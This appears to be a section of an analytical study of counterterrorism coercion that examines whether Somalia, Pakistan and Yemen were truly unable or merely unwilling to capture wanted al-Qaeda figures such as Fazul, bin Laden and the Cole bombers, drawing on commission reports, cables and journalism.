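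The host now wanted to comply, but it depended on foreigners to pursue the suspects. Between 8 and 10 January 2007, American aircraft attacked the area around Ras Kamboni, a coastal village near the Kenyan border. Somali officials wrongly announced that Fazul was dead. In February, according to The Long War Journal's *Somalia* (2007), Somalia deported 39 people to Ethiopia for interrogation, including Fazul's wife. The government could hand over people it held, but it had more trouble finding and capturing them. Al-Sudani reportedly died in the fighting of 2007, and American commandos in helicopters killed Nabhan in southern Somalia in September 2009.

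By then Sheikh Sharif was president. He had gone into exile when the Courts fell, joined the transitional government under a peace deal, and taken office in January 2009. Al-Shabaab, which had grown out of the Courts' most militant wing, now held much of the south and was trying to overthrow him, and Fazul was one of its senior commanders. An outsider could reasonably have wondered in 2006 whether Sheikh Sharif wanted Fazul found, but had little reason to once he was president. His government's failure to find Fazul over the next two years is therefore much better evidence of real inability than anything the Courts said.

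### A wrong turn in Mogadishu

On the night of 7 June 2011, a vehicle pulled up at a government checkpoint in Mogadishu. Abdi Hassan, a 22-year-old soldier, told the Associated Press (2011) that he ordered the driver to switch off the headlights and turn on the lights inside. The driver replied that his passengers were "the elders", meaning leaders of al-Shabaab. Hassan said he did not know the elders. Soldiers killed Fazul and another man in the shooting that followed. The Institute for Security Studies' *Killing of Fazul Abdullah Mohammed in Somalia a blow to Al Shabaab* explains that Fazul had lost his way and was carrying a false South African passport in the name of Daniel Robinson.

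Official versions differ on how the shooting began. A military commander told DW (*Terrorist killed*, 2011) that Fazul had refused to stop at the roadblock. The soldiers do not seem to have known whom they had shot. The Long War Journal's *Al Qaeda’s East Africa chief Fazul Mohammed killed in Somalia* (2011) reports that Radio Mogadishu first called the dead man "Abdurrahman Canadian". Fazul's trainees in Lower Juba knew him by almost exactly that name, according to the Institute for Security Studies, so somebody on the government's side had apparently heard the alias without knowing whose it was. An official told the Associated Press that they had identified Fazul by comparing the body with old pictures, and the government confirmed his death on 11 June.

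The Jamestown Foundation's *June 2011 Briefs* (2011) gives a rival account from an unnamed government source, who claimed the killing was an intelligence operation. In this account, agents exploited a quarrel over money inside Fazul's network, and his driver took the wrong turn on purpose.

The government had an obvious reason to prefer this story to one about luck, but the story fits badly with the other details. The Institute for Security Studies names the driver as a Kenyan extremist, and GlobalPost's *East Africa Al Qaeda mastermind confirmed killed in Somalia* (2011) identifies the second man killed as a known Kenyan extremist. So the supposed accomplice probably died beside his victim, after trying to talk the car through the checkpoint. Officers who had set such a trap would also have known whose body they had. Secrecy could explain why the soldiers didn't know, but it doesn't explain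 well why state radio gave the wrong name.

If the killing was luck, it shows that the government could stop Fazul once he drove up to its soldiers, but it is almost no evidence that the government could locate him. Nobody else had located him either, despite an American reward of $5 million. A coercer would have been wrong to take the news from Mogadishu as proof that Sheikh Sharif could have delivered Fazul all along.

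Still, the checkpoint was a form of state capacity. In mid-2006 the transitional government had no soldiers on Mogadishu's streets, so Fazul could have taken a wrong turn without meeting any. By 2011 it had posts in part of the city and at least one soldier who would not wave the elders through. A government that cannot find a man can still improve its chances of catching him by accident, and a coercer can check whether it is doing so.

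### Whether a collapsed state is a good refuge

Fazul stayed free for almost thirteen years after the embassy bombings and spent much of that time in Somalia. *Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa*, a 2007 study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, nevertheless argues that a country without a government is a poor hiding place, contrary to the common belief that his case seems to support. The study draws on 27 captured al-Qaeda documents, most from 1992 to 1994, when the group sent operatives to Somalia to set up training camps and find recruits.

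Al-Qaeda found it expensive to operate amid Somalia's anarchy. On one journey to Lu'uq, 80 local men had to guard eight Arabs. One operative estimated that a camp would cost at least $130,000 for three months, before payments to the local tribe. He also complained that a Somali ally had taken $20,000 on behalf of a council that did not even have maps of enemy positions. Few Somalis would give up their clan's protection for foreigners who might soon leave. After visiting the camps, al-Qaeda's military chief, Abu Hafs, recommended holding the training courses in Khartoum instead.

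Somalia's anarchy also made it easier for al-Qaeda's enemies to enter, because no government could keep out the Ethiopian troops who raided Islamist bases in 1996 and 1997 or the American aircraft of January 2007. Kenya, by contrast, had usable roads, Western targets and a police force too weak to catch al-Qaeda, while its sovereignty kept foreign armies away. The researchers conclude that weakly governed states suit such groups better than collapsed ones.

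The captured letters are good evidence of how hard it was to build camps and recruit fighters in years when American and UN troops were in the country. A fugitive needs much less, perhaps a house, some loyal guards and neighbours who keep quiet. The researchers grant that Somalia gave al-Qaeda occasional passage and temporary refuge, and temporary refuge is what matters to a coercer that wants three particular men.

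One of the study's supporting claims is also doubtful. The researchers write that no major international attack had been supported out of Somalia since American military operations began in 2001. But Frazer told senators that the 2002 attack on the Mombasa hotel was planned from Somalia, and The Washington Times reported that FBI and Kenyan police investigations had concluded the same about both that attack and the Nairobi bombing. If they were right, al-Qaeda planned attacks in Somalia, which had no police, and carried them out in Kenya, where the targets were. In that case, it makes little sense to rank the two countries as refuges.

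The researchers' most useful evidence may be an exception, Ras Kamboni, which they thought was the one place in Somalia where al-Qaeda might have established a lasting presence. Al-Qaeda's men kept bandits out and guarded the well there, and the local fishermen asked them to stay and govern. A fugitive seems to do best where whoever keeps order welcomes him, whether or not foreign governments recognise that authority. Fazul later had similar conditions over a larger area under al-Shabaab.

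Recognition matters more for what outsiders can do. The raid that killed Nabhan supports the West Point argument, because the United States could strike in al-Shabaab's territory without confronting a government that controlled it. When a host without that control truthfully says it cannot surrender someone, the claim is easier to believe, and the coercer needs its help less. But shelter in a working state did not protect bin Laden permanently either. American commandos killed him in Pakistan five weeks before Fazul reached the checkpoint.

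## Compare the claim with the record: Pakistan, 2001 to 2011

After American commandos killed bin Laden in May 2011 in Abbottabad, a garrison town north of Islamabad, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, wrote that "he was not anywhere we had anticipated he would be." Inter Press Service (2011) reported Zardari's column and the foreign ministry's denial that it had known of the raid in advance. Somalia's government could explain its failure to find Fazul by pointing out that it barely had an army. Pakistan, however, had one of the largest armies in the world and an intelligence service, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), that seemed to know everything that happened in the country. When a host is this capable, an outsider can compare its claim of inability with what it has managed in similar cases.

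### The men Pakistan caught

After the attacks of September 2001, Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, sided with the United States, and Pakistani police and intelligence officers joined the hunt for al-Qaeda. Six senior al-Qaeda men were captured in Pakistani cities over the next four years.

| Date | Man | City | What he had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Abu Zubaydah | Faisalabad | Helped recruits reach training camps |
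| September 2002 | Ramzi bin al-Shibh | Karachi | Coordinated the 2001 attacks from Germany |
| March 2003 | Khalid Sheikh Mohammed | Rawalpindi | Planned the 2001 attacks |
| April 2003 | Khalid bin Attash | Karachi | Helped prepare the bombing of the warship USS Cole |
| July 2004 | Ahmed Khalfan Ghailani | Gujrat | Took part in the 1998 embassy bombings |
| May 2005 | Abu Faraj al-Libi | Mardan | Ranked third in al-Qaeda |

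All six ended up in American custody. In his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), Musharraf wrote that Pakistan had captured 689 people and handed 369 of them to the United States. He had reason to inflate these figures, which mix the planners of the 2001 attacks with minor suspects. Still, Pakistan could clearly seize a wanted man in a city and hand him over. It also lost many soldiers fighting militants, almost 3,000 by the government's count in a September 2011 newspaper advertisement.

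The arrests are weaker evidence that Pakistan could find a wanted man by itself, because a state that can arrest someone at a known address may still be unable to find the address. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, writes in Brookings' *Pakistan's Osama bin Laden Report* that the CIA captured Khalid Sheikh Mohammed inside a closed military zone without telling the ISI whom it was looking for. Mark Kelton, who ran the CIA's station in Islamabad in 2011, called the ISI "a great partner" in counterterrorism in PBS News' *Inside the intel that led to Osama bin Laden's killing* (2026) and said it had helped deliver great victories.

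Quick handovers may have made Pakistan's own search harder. The Abbottabad Commission, which Pakistan set up to investigate the raid and bin Laden's years in the country, complained that the authorities rushed senior detainees to the Americans without questioning them thoroughly. But according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the commission also found that bin Attash provided the first major breakthrough in the hunt by identifying bin Laden's courier, Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. (The commission dated bin Attash's arrest to 2002, a year too early.) From 2009 the CIA gave the ISI four telephone numbers connected with the courier but did not explain why they mattered, so the Americans knew more than Pakistan about a lead that had begun with an arrest in Karachi.

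### The men it left alone

Pakistan treated some armed groups differently from others. In October 2009 the army sent about 30,000 troops into South Waziristan, a tribal district on the Afghan border, against the Pakistani Taliban, who were attacking the Pakistani state. It launched no such offensive in neighbouring North Waziristan against the Haqqani network, which was attacking American troops in Afghanistan. The network's founder, Jalaluddin Haqqani, was the Taliban minister who had told an American diplomat in 1999 that it might be best to leave bin Laden where he was.

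Pakistani commanders said that they were overstretched, which is plausible for an army that had lost so many men. On 22 September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a graver charge. He told a Senate committee that the Haqqani network "acts as a veritable arm" of the ISI and had attacked the US embassy in Kabul that month with the agency's support. Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, rejected the accusation. If Mullen was right, overstretch cannot be the whole explanation, because a shortage of troops might explain leaving the group alone but not helping it.

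*Unpacking the Abbotabad Commission Report* (Tankel 2013) explains that civilian officials could not tell which militants they were free to pursue, because the ISI cracked down on some and supported others. Many feared that the military would retaliate against them professionally, so they did nothing. A policeman who noticed a strange house with barbed wire on its walls might reasonably have wondered whether the ISI was protecting the people inside. Protecting some militants could thus make Pakistan worse at finding even those whom no official was protecting.

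### Nine years in Pakistan

KASU's *Key Takeaways From Pakistan's Report On Osama bin Laden* (2013) summarises the commission's account of bin Laden's movements. He arrived in Pakistan in the spring or summer of 2002 and lived in at least six places, including South Waziristan, Peshawar and the Swat valley. From August 2005 until his death he lived in a house in Abbottabad, less than a mile from Pakistan's main military academy. Its walls were 18 feet high and topped with barbed wire. The household burned its rubbish, had no telephone, and used four electricity connections to disguise how many people lived there. A house survey nevertheless listed the building as uninhabited when at least 25 people were living in it.

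Some of these signs are less damning than they look. The household paid no property tax, but Tankel points out that fewer than one Pakistani in ten pays tax, and that electricity fraud and false identity cards are common too. In Dawn's *Excerpts from Abbottabad Commission report* (2013), Major Amir Aziz, an army officer who lived nearby, testifies that there were similar houses in the area, though he found the lack of activity "somewhat strange". The house's closeness to the academy is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Khalid Sheikh Mohammed hid just as close to the army's headquarters and nobody has established that the army was sheltering him.

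Aziz also claimed that the ISI had raided the compound during its construction and exchanged fire with people there. The ISI denied this and said it had raided the suspected home of an al-Qaeda leader about two kilometres away. The commission doubted Aziz's reliability. But the ISI had good reason to look in Abbottabad, because even by its own account its officers had once hunted al-Qaeda there, and early in 2011 Pakistan arrested Umar Patek, an Indonesian militant, in the same town.

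Pakistani officials gave different accounts after the raid. Zardari said the authorities had not known where bin Laden was. The foreign ministry said the ISI had been sharing information about the compound with the CIA since 2009. Both could be true, because an agency can pass on leads about a house without knowing who lives in it. But an Al Jazeera correspondent quoted by Inter Press Service said the prime minister, Yousuf Raza Gilani, had answered "yes we did know". If Gilani meant bin Laden's whereabouts, his answer contradicts Zardari's.

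American officials were suspicious of Pakistan before and after the raid. In May 2010 the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said she believed that people "somewhere in this government" knew where bin Laden was (Hayes and Joscelyn, 2011). A year later the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told House members that "either they were involved or incompetent" (NDTV). John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, thought it "inconceivable" that bin Laden had no support system in Pakistan, but he would not guess whether officials belonged to it (The White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney and Assistant to the President*, 2011).

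The Americans considered a joint raid with Pakistan but rejected it early. "They might alert the targets," Panetta explained in TIME's *CIA Chief*. This decision is poor evidence that Pakistan was sheltering bin Laden. Panetta's aides were only 60% to 80% sure that bin Laden was in the house, and Kelton also worried about leaks in Washington. Because a warning from any one officer could have ended the best chance in a decade, even a small risk of a leak would have justified secrecy. Obama did not have to decide whether Pakistan was unable or unwilling, since in 2008 he had promised to strike if it "cannot or will not act".

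The fear of leaks gained some support within weeks. Good Morning America's *Pakistan officials colluding militants US presents evidence* describes the escape in 2011 of militants who were making bombs for use against Americans in Afghanistan. A senior Pakistani official admitted suspecting that somebody had tipped them off. Those militants were fighting in Afghanistan, where the ISI had favoured groups, so their escape is weaker evidence of whether anyone would have warned bin Laden.

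### What the Abbottabad Commission found

The commission, led by the judge Javed Iqbal, interviewed more than 200 witnesses. The government suppressed the commission's report until Al Jazeera published a leaked copy in July 2013. In DW's *The bin Laden report* (2013), the analyst Michael Kugelman said that Pakistan's foreign ministry had confirmed the document was authentic.

The commission's central finding was "culpable negligence and incompetence at almost all levels of government", which it considered more or less conclusively established, according to Dawn. It also wrote that "connivance, collaboration and cooperation at some levels cannot be ruled out", and that any deniable support might have come from "outside formal structures of the intelligence establishment", but it found no hard evidence of such help. The Jerusalem Post's *Pakistani incompetence allowed bin Laden to find shelter*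 quotes it as saying that connivance "has not been established at any level", in a passage that also deals with Pakistan's failure to detect the CIA's network.

Witnesses disagreed about whether bin Laden might have had helpers. The head of military intelligence denied that the agencies contained rogue elements. But the army's adjutant general conceded that some retired officers could have helped shelter him, according to Gateway House's *What the Abbottabad report reveals*.

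The commission's failure to establish connivance should hardly change an outsider's estimate of whether officials helped bin Laden. After the raid, the ISI did not try to trace his earlier addresses or follow up on what detainees had said, and it kept other agencies from doing so. An inquiry that depended on the ISI for evidence would probably have found no proof whether or not an officer had helped him. The finding of incompetence deserves more weight because Pakistani officials were condemning their own institutions in a document the government did not want to publish. But incompetence was also safer to admit than connivance. The Los Angeles Times' *Leaked Pakistan report faults government for failing to find Bin Laden* notes that the ISI's chief, Ahmed Shuja Pasha, admitted in parliament that his side had failed to detect bin Laden or the helicopters, and that lawmakers let him keep his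 job.

The commission was too hard on the ISI in one respect. It complained that Pakistani agencies had missed the house for nearly six years, while the CIA had recognised it as a probable hideout almost immediately. But the CIA was already following the courier when it reached the house, which made the barbed wire and burned rubbish much easier to interpret. Even then, months of surveillance did not produce a photograph of bin Laden, and estimates of the height of a man the CIA watched pacing in the garden ranged from five foot six to six foot three.

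The commission found that the ISI had conducted "no real search" for bin Laden. The agency gave up in about 2005, but accounts differ on why. Tankel says the ISI lost interest when American intelligence stopped arriving. Gateway House reports that it relied on an American presumption that bin Laden was dead, which the commission called naive because the Americans never stopped looking. The Century Foundation's *Killing bin Laden* adds that nobody had "systematically checked out" claims that he was in Pakistan.

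Zardari may have told the truth when he said that Pakistan did not know where bin Laden was. But a host whose agency has abandoned the search has chosen to remain ignorant, so it is not strictly unable to find the wanted man, though it is not quite pretending either. Panetta said Pakistan was either involved or incompetent, which leaves out this possibility.

### What bin Laden wrote

The commandos carried away al-Qaeda's correspondence, so Pakistani officials had no chance to edit this evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Letters from Abbottabad* (2012) describes the first public selection, 17 documents dating from September 2006 to April 2011. The CIA released about 470,000 more files in 2017.

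Bin Laden's letters suggest that Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, was not protecting him. In October 2010 he discussed how his son Hamza could avoid surveillance while moving through Pakistan, according to Tribal Analysis Center's *Abbottabad Letters Index*. *Osama requested safe house in Peshawar for his son Hamza* (Roggio, 2012) quotes him warning his deputy, Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, not to share secrets with a contact called al-Baluchi, because some of al-Baluchi's associates had ties to the ISI. Early in 2011 he told Atiyah to move from Waziristan to the Abbottabad area and gave detailed instructions for the journey. War on the Rocks points out that he did not tell Atiyah to contact any trusted Pakistani officer on the way.

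Bin Laden's security seems to have depended mainly on two brothers, one of them al-Kuwaiti, who shopped for the household and carried his letters. *The Last Days of Osama bin Laden* (Bergen, 2021) reports that by early 2011 both were fed up with the risks, and bin Laden feared that his arrangements were falling apart. A state that was knowingly sheltering him could have found him new guards.

Roggio notes, however, that bin Laden told Atiyah only to keep family matters from al-Baluchi, not to break off contact with him. In another letter, from July 2010, Atiyah reported to bin Laden that parts of the Pakistani government were trying to negotiate with al-Qaeda. Long War Journal's *Osama bin Laden's Files* (2015) describes dealings that involved the ISI, the Pakistani Taliban and the brother of Nawaz Sharif, who later became prime minister. Officials in touch with al-Qaeda, even through intermediaries,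 did not necessarily know about the house in Abbottabad, but they had a lead, because Atiyah was exchanging letters with bin Laden.

The papers are good evidence against an arrangement that bin Laden knew about, but they don't rule out that officers watched him without his knowledge. The journalist Robert Fisk told Al Jazeera that after the raid he had asked a Pakistani contact how anyone could have missed so large a house. The contact answered that "sometimes it's better to survey people than to attack them". He may have been admitting to surveillance, or trying to make a failure look deliberate.

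### The writers who think officials knew

In London Review of Books' *The Killing of Osama bin Laden*, the American journalist Seymour Hersh called it a blatant lie that Kayani and Pasha had not known of the raid in advance. He wrote that the ISI had held bin Laden prisoner since 2006 and that a Pakistani intelligence officer sold the secret to the CIA. Panetta rejected this, saying that bin Laden "was not in the custody of Pakistan", as Business Insider's *CNN* reported. Hudson Institute's *What Pakistan Knew About the Bin Laden Raid* asks why Pakistani officials, if they had helped with the raid, did not demand credit for it, since that would have softened criticism that they had protected him earlier. Bin Laden's letters also count against Hersh's account, because a prisoner of the ISI would hardly have invited his deputy to live nearby.

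Carlotta Gall of The New York Times reported in 2014 that the ISI had run a special desk for bin Laden under an officer who reported to no superior (PBS News Hour, *NYT report*). If that officer kept the secret to himself, Pakistan was a divided state, and Zardari and most of the ISI could have been honest. But Gall's source also said that the top military commanders knew of the desk. If so, the generals were refusing in disguise while the president repeated what they told him. Her account is harder to reconcile with bin Laden's fear of the ISI, unless the desk was watching him without his knowledge.

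The Pakistani journalist Azaz Syed also says that some people in Pakistan knew about bin Laden's presence. According to JournalismPakistan's *Some in Pakistan knew about Bin Ladens presence says journalist Azaz Syed*, he named a retired colonel who ran a security company as the CIA's informant. He placed the tip-off at the American embassy in the United Arab Emirates, while Hersh placed it in Islamabad. Aziz's testimony apparently describes the same colonel, who had a bulletproof car and a new camera and was interested in buying Aziz's land. The colonel left Pakistan immediately after the raid, and the commission found it strange that the ISI cleared him of any role. If Syed is right, though, the colonel helped the Americans find bin Laden, which does not show that the ISI was hiding him.

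On the other side, Mike Rogers, chairman of the House intelligence committee, saw no evidence that senior Pakistani officials had known. He argued in PBS's *House Intel Chair* that Washington could not have kept hard evidence of high-level complicity secret. Washington did keep the compound secret for months, which Kelton called a miracle, but hiding proof of complicity for fifteen years would be much harder. The writers who accuse the generals have relied heavily on unnamed officials, and their accounts conflict. Retired officers or a few serving ones may still have helped, since a small group can leave little trace.

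### What a mixed record proves

Success against some targets disproves a general claim of inability. By 2011 Pakistan had repeatedly arrested al-Qaeda leaders, so it could not credibly claim to be incapable of doing so. It is less clear how much can be inferred from those arrests about its failure to find bin Laden.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a willing Pakistan had a 70% chance of catching each of seven senior men, the six in the table and bin Laden. It would catch all seven only about one time in twelve, so an outsider should expect at least one to escape. It would miss bin Laden 30% of the time, while a Pakistan that was sheltering him would always leave him free. His remaining free would then multiply the odds that Pakistan was sheltering him by a little more than three. But bin Laden was probably harder to find than the others, since he stayed indoors and used neither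 telephone nor internet. If a willing Pakistan would have missed such a man 80% of the time, his remaining free would multiply the odds by only 1.25. The strength of this evidence therefore depends heavily on how hard the particular target was to find.

A more useful comparison is with tasks that the host certainly wanted to complete. Baitullah Mehsud led the Pakistani Taliban in a war against Pakistan's own army and remained free until an American drone killed him in August 2009. On the night of the Abbottabad raid, the armed forces had strong reason to stop foreign troops from landing beside their academy, yet the air force learned of the attack from television, according to KASU. Unless Hersh is right and the generals had agreed to the raid, that failure makes it easier to believe that Pakistan had overlooked bin Laden's house.

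Neither comparison fits bin Laden's case exactly. Mehsud had a mountain district and many armed followers between him and the state, and the helicopters used gaps in Pakistan's radar coverage. From August 2005 the police could have driven to bin Laden's door. Pakistan's only possible excuse was that it did not know he was there. The agency responsible for finding him had stopped looking at about the time he moved in.

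## Offer help and watch what happens to it: Yemen, 2000 to 2011

When al-Qaeda bombed the American warship USS Cole in Aden harbour on 12 October 2000, killing 17 sailors, Yemen had no list of arrests like the one against which outsiders could measure Pakistan's failure to find bin Laden. When a host has little record to consult, a coercer can test its claim of inability by supplying what it says it lacks, such as intelligence, training, money or foreigners to do the job, and watching whether the host uses it on the wanted man. The help should change the result if the host lacked only the means, but should go to other uses if the host had decided not to act.

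The American inquiry in Yemen began badly. Soufan (2008), who worked on it as an FBI agent, reports in *Coddling Terrorists In Yemen* that some officials tried to persuade the bureau that a malfunction aboard the ship had caused the explosion, and that President Ali Abdullah Saleh asked Washington to pay for the damage to the port. But in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Saleh promised President Bush that he would act against al-Qaeda. Edmund Hull (2011), who had just arrived as American ambassador, recalls in his memoir, *High-Value Target*, that officials were arguing over whether Yemen was a "partner or target". He favored partnership, so his confidence in Saleh should be discounted somewhat, though he also reports a good deal that counts against Saleh.

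### Nineteen men lost in Marib

The two most important suspects were Abu Ali al-Harithi, who led al-Qaeda in Yemen, and Mohamed Hamdi al-Ahdal, who raised its money. Yemen already knew where they were, in the tribal country east of the capital, Sanaa. Saleh asked Hull for body armour and told him that Yemeni forces would go in if talks about the suspects' surrender failed within two days, but the forces took eight days to move.

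Yemeni forces went in on 18 December 2001 with armoured personnel carriers, which made surprise impossible. Al-Harithi had gone by the time they searched his compound. At the village of Husn al-Jallal, in Marib province, officers were still negotiating a search for al-Ahdal when a Yemeni air force jet broke the sound barrier overhead. Tribesmen opened fire, killing 19 officers and soldiers and destroying several vehicles, and al-Ahdal also got away.

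By Hull's account, officials in Washington gave Saleh's determination to act more weight than the failure of his troops, and the raid strengthened those who favoured partnership. But the deaths of 19 soldiers are better evidence of the army's inability than of Saleh's determination. He had not chosen to lose them, since the shooting started because of a pilot's blunder during a negotiation. A president who had quietly let the suspects leave could have sent the same column, expecting it to search empty houses. According to CBS News' *U.S. Kills Top Al Qaeda Suspect*, government forces entered that part of Marib only with the permission of local chiefs. The soldiers died when that arrangement broke down. Yemen had located the suspects but could not reach and seize them.

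### A strike with Yemen's consent

The United States then helped with those two steps. According to Airwars' *Yemen*, the CIA's director, George Tenet, gave Saleh helicopters, eavesdropping equipment and 100 Army Special Forces soldiers to train an anti-terrorism unit. In return, Saleh let the CIA fly armed Predator drones over the country. American eavesdroppers working with Yemeni intelligence tracked al-Harithi's telephones, and on 3 November 2002 a drone killed him and several companions in a car about 100 miles east of Sanaa.

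This was the clearest result the test produced in Yemen. The army had been unable to reach al-Harithi, and with American help he was killed within a year of the failed raid. Saleh's consent to the strike is also better evidence of his willingness than his acceptance of the helicopters, because he could have used helicopters against any of his enemies, while an American drone hunting al-Harithi was of no other use to him. Still, the strike could not show whether Yemen's own forces had become able to arrest anyone in Marib.

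Saleh's consent hurt him politically at home. The government said that a gas canister had exploded in the car, but then Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, acknowledged the operation on CNN, which replayed the clip repeatedly. Opposition politicians attacked Saleh for giving away Yemen's sovereignty, and the government had to admit that it had asked for American help. Hull writes that Saleh concluded that working with the Americans could be effective but not discreet.

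### Where the training went

The United States and Britain trained several Yemeni units, and Saleh used them in different ways. The first two rows of the table come from Hull. The third draws on the U.S. Embassy in Sanaa's *Yemen's Counter Terrorism Unit Stretched Thin* (2009), one of several secret cables that WikiLeaks later published, and the fourth on the embassy's *General Petraeus' Meeting with Saleh On Security Assistance, AQAP Strikes* (2010).

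| Help | What Yemen did with it |
|---|---|
| Training and weapons for the Special Operations Forces, which Saleh's son commanded | Kept them mainly to protect the regime, and held them back when militants killed six people in Abyan province in 2003 |
| Training and equipment for the interior ministry's Central Security Forces, which Saleh's nephew commanded | Used them to raid a militant's house near Sanaa in 2002 and to defeat the Abyan militants |
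| Training and money for the Counter Terrorism Unit | Sent it north in 2009 to fight the Houthis, a rebel movement |
| About 50 planned training missions with the air force in 2009 | Held four of them |

The first two units had similar training and equipment, and both had commanders from the president's family. One hunted militants and the other guarded the palace because Saleh had given them those jobs, not because their skills differed.

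The Counter Terrorism Unit was a poor choice for a war in the mountains. Christian Science Monitor's *Yemen diverted US counterrorism aid meant to tackle Al Qaeda, WikiLeaks reveals* quotes the embassy's judgment that the unit had suffered heavy casualties and had been "derailed from its principal mission". Yemen argued that fighting the Houthis was counterterrorism too. Its foreign minister, Abu Bakr al-Qirbi, was franker with CNN, saying that "our fault was that we spared al Qaeda" because of the wars against the Houthis and southern secessionists, according to APA's *Yemeni official*. He was describing the government's priorities. It lacked the troops to fight everyone at once, and it used what it had, including American aid, against the enemies it feared most.

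The diversion makes Yemen's later failures hard to interpret. In the summer of 2009, after General David Petraeus, the American commander for the region, visited, Saleh sent another nephew to Marib to act against al-Qaeda. Government forces shelled a tribal house by mistake. In the fight that followed, they lost several tanks, and al-Qaeda captured seven soldiers. The failure closely resembled the one in 2001, but after nearly eight years of training, an outsider could no longer blame it simply on a lack of means. Distance was not always the obstacle either. The U.S. State Department's *Yemen*, the embassy's terrorism report for 2009, notes that the security forces were weak outside the cities, but it also counts at least 35 known al-Qaeda operatives living in Sanaa.

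### Two escapes

Yemen had arrested many of the men behind the Cole attack, so the question in their case was whether it could hold them. On 11 April 2003 ten suspects dug through a wall of a jail in Aden and escaped. One was Jamal al-Badawi, who had helped organise the bombing. The jail belonged to the Political Security Organization, the main intelligence service. Hull had not known the ten men were in Aden, and learned of the escape from journalists.

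The government's response counts against the idea that Saleh had planned the escape. He dismissed the service's powerful chief in Aden, although Hull knew of no proof that the chief had been complicit. In November 2003 Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, came to Sanaa with a harsh message about the escape, and Hull told Saleh of reports that al-Ahdal was in the city. Yemeni forces surrounded al-Ahdal that month and he surrendered. Saleh's staff had not disputed the reports, so they may already have known, in which case the Americans added pressure rather than information. By March 2004 Yemen had recaptured al-Badawi, and Mueller sent written thanks.

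The second escape did far more harm. In February 2006, 23 al-Qaeda prisoners crawled through a tunnel to a nearby mosque from a Sanaa prison run by the same service. They included Nasir al-Wahayshi and Qasim al-Raymi, who went on to lead al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the group behind the attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009.

Hull reports that the escaped prisoners had outside help with tools and could keep guards out of their section, and that a military court convicted a dozen of the service's officers of collusion. Boutton goes further in *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket*. He thinks Saleh learned from the 2005 cut in US aid that without al-Qaeda, Yemen was just another poor country, and that the escapes and later amnesties were partly ways of getting security aid back. He finds more generally that such aid can prolong the problem it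 is meant to solve.

Boutton has a motive and a suggestive sequence of events, but no evidence of an order from Saleh. If Saleh hoped for a quick reward, he was disappointed. American economic aid was $8 million in 2006, $12 million in 2007 and $9 million in 2008. In September 2006, suicide bombers attacked the oil and gas facilities that funded his government. A divided state fits the evidence better, with intelligence officers helping prisoners whom the president would rather have kept in custody. Even so, Saleh chose to leave the same service in charge of al-Qaeda prisoners after the first escape.

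### Jamal al-Badawi's cell

A Yemeni court had sentenced al-Badawi to death in 2004, a sentence later commuted to 15 years, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. He escaped through the tunnel in 2006, and the United States offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. In October 2007 he surrendered after months of negotiation. Within two weeks reporters learned that he was at home in Aden, receiving visitors.

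The White House called this "deeply disappointing", while Yemen's interior ministry insisted that al-Badawi was in detention, according to JURIST's *Yemen official denies release of USS Cole bomber* (2007). Washington put off signing a $20.6 million development grant, and almost at once Yemen was able to produce him. Yemen Times' *Al-Badawi still detained* (2007) quotes the State Department's spokesman saying that an embassy officer had "physically laid eyes" on him in jail. In December a Yemeni weekly reported that he was out again. By May 2008, according to New York Sun's *Probe of USS Cole Bombing Hits A Wall in Struggle Against Qaeda*, every man convicted of the attack had escaped or gone free with official permission, and the government had secretly released al-Badawi.

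The offer of money tested whether Yemen could hold al-Badawi. He was in a cell when $20.6 million depended on it, which showed that Yemen was able to hold him. Gregory Johnsen, a scholar of Yemen, wrote in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center that Yemen released al-Badawi because it had promised him freedom if he committed no violence inside the country. It wanted other militants to trust such promises, and it cared less about punishing an old attack on an American ship than about preventing the next attack on its own soil. In the terms used earlier, this was a refusal in disguise, though one with an understandable motive.

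The Americans then cancelled the grant. Hull, by then retired, thought this punished the wrong people, because the money was meant to support Yemen's few economic reformers, who had not released anybody.

Other prisoners may have been harder to keep in jail. In September 2009 Saleh offered to put Yemenis returning from the American prison at Guantánamo Bay directly in Yemeni jails. The embassy privately judged that public pressure or the courts would force him to free them within weeks. Unlike al-Badawi, though, those men had no Yemeni convictions.

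### Help that Saleh would not be seen taking

The judgment about Guantánamo comes from the U.S. Embassy in Sanaa's *Brennan-Saleh Meeting Sep 6, 2009* (2009), which records a talk between Saleh and John Brennan, then President Obama's deputy national security adviser. Saleh offered the United States free use of Yemen's land, air and sea to strike AQAP. He said that because he had given the Americans an "open door on terrorism", he was not responsible if the group attacked them. He also asked for more money and equipment.

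The ambassador, Stephen Seche, suspected that Saleh's unlimited invitation was a way to outsource the fight against al-Qaeda and keep his own troops for the Houthis. Such an invitation would normally be strong evidence of good faith, but the test has a weakness, because a host can accept the most generous help available and use it as a reason to do nothing itself. Consent to foreign strikes shows that the host will not protect the target, but we still don't know how hard it would try on its own.

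American missiles hit suspected AQAP sites that December, and Yemen claimed the strikes as its own. On 2 January 2010 Petraeus told Saleh that he had requested $150 million in security assistance for the year, up from $67 million in 2009. He also proposed placing Americans with live intelligence feeds inside the area of operations. Saleh refused, saying "You cannot enter the operations area" and that American casualties would harm future efforts. But he agreed to let American bombers circle out of sight outside Yemeni territory and strike when intelligence allowed, and he told Petraeus, "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours."

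A president who wanted to shield AQAP would have had as much reason to refuse the bombers as the advisers, since either could get its leaders killed. Saleh refused only the advisers, whom Yemenis would see. After the row over the 2002 strike, he had reason to worry about visible American help. Time's *In Yemen, a WikiLeaks Whiskey Controversy* quotes an opposition member of parliament who warned that direct American action "draws people to violence". His refusal is therefore weak evidence that he was only pretending to be unable to act. A coercer in Petraeus's position can learn more by repeating a rejected offer in a less conspicuous form. If the host still refuses, the danger of a backlash at home becomes a less convincing explanation.

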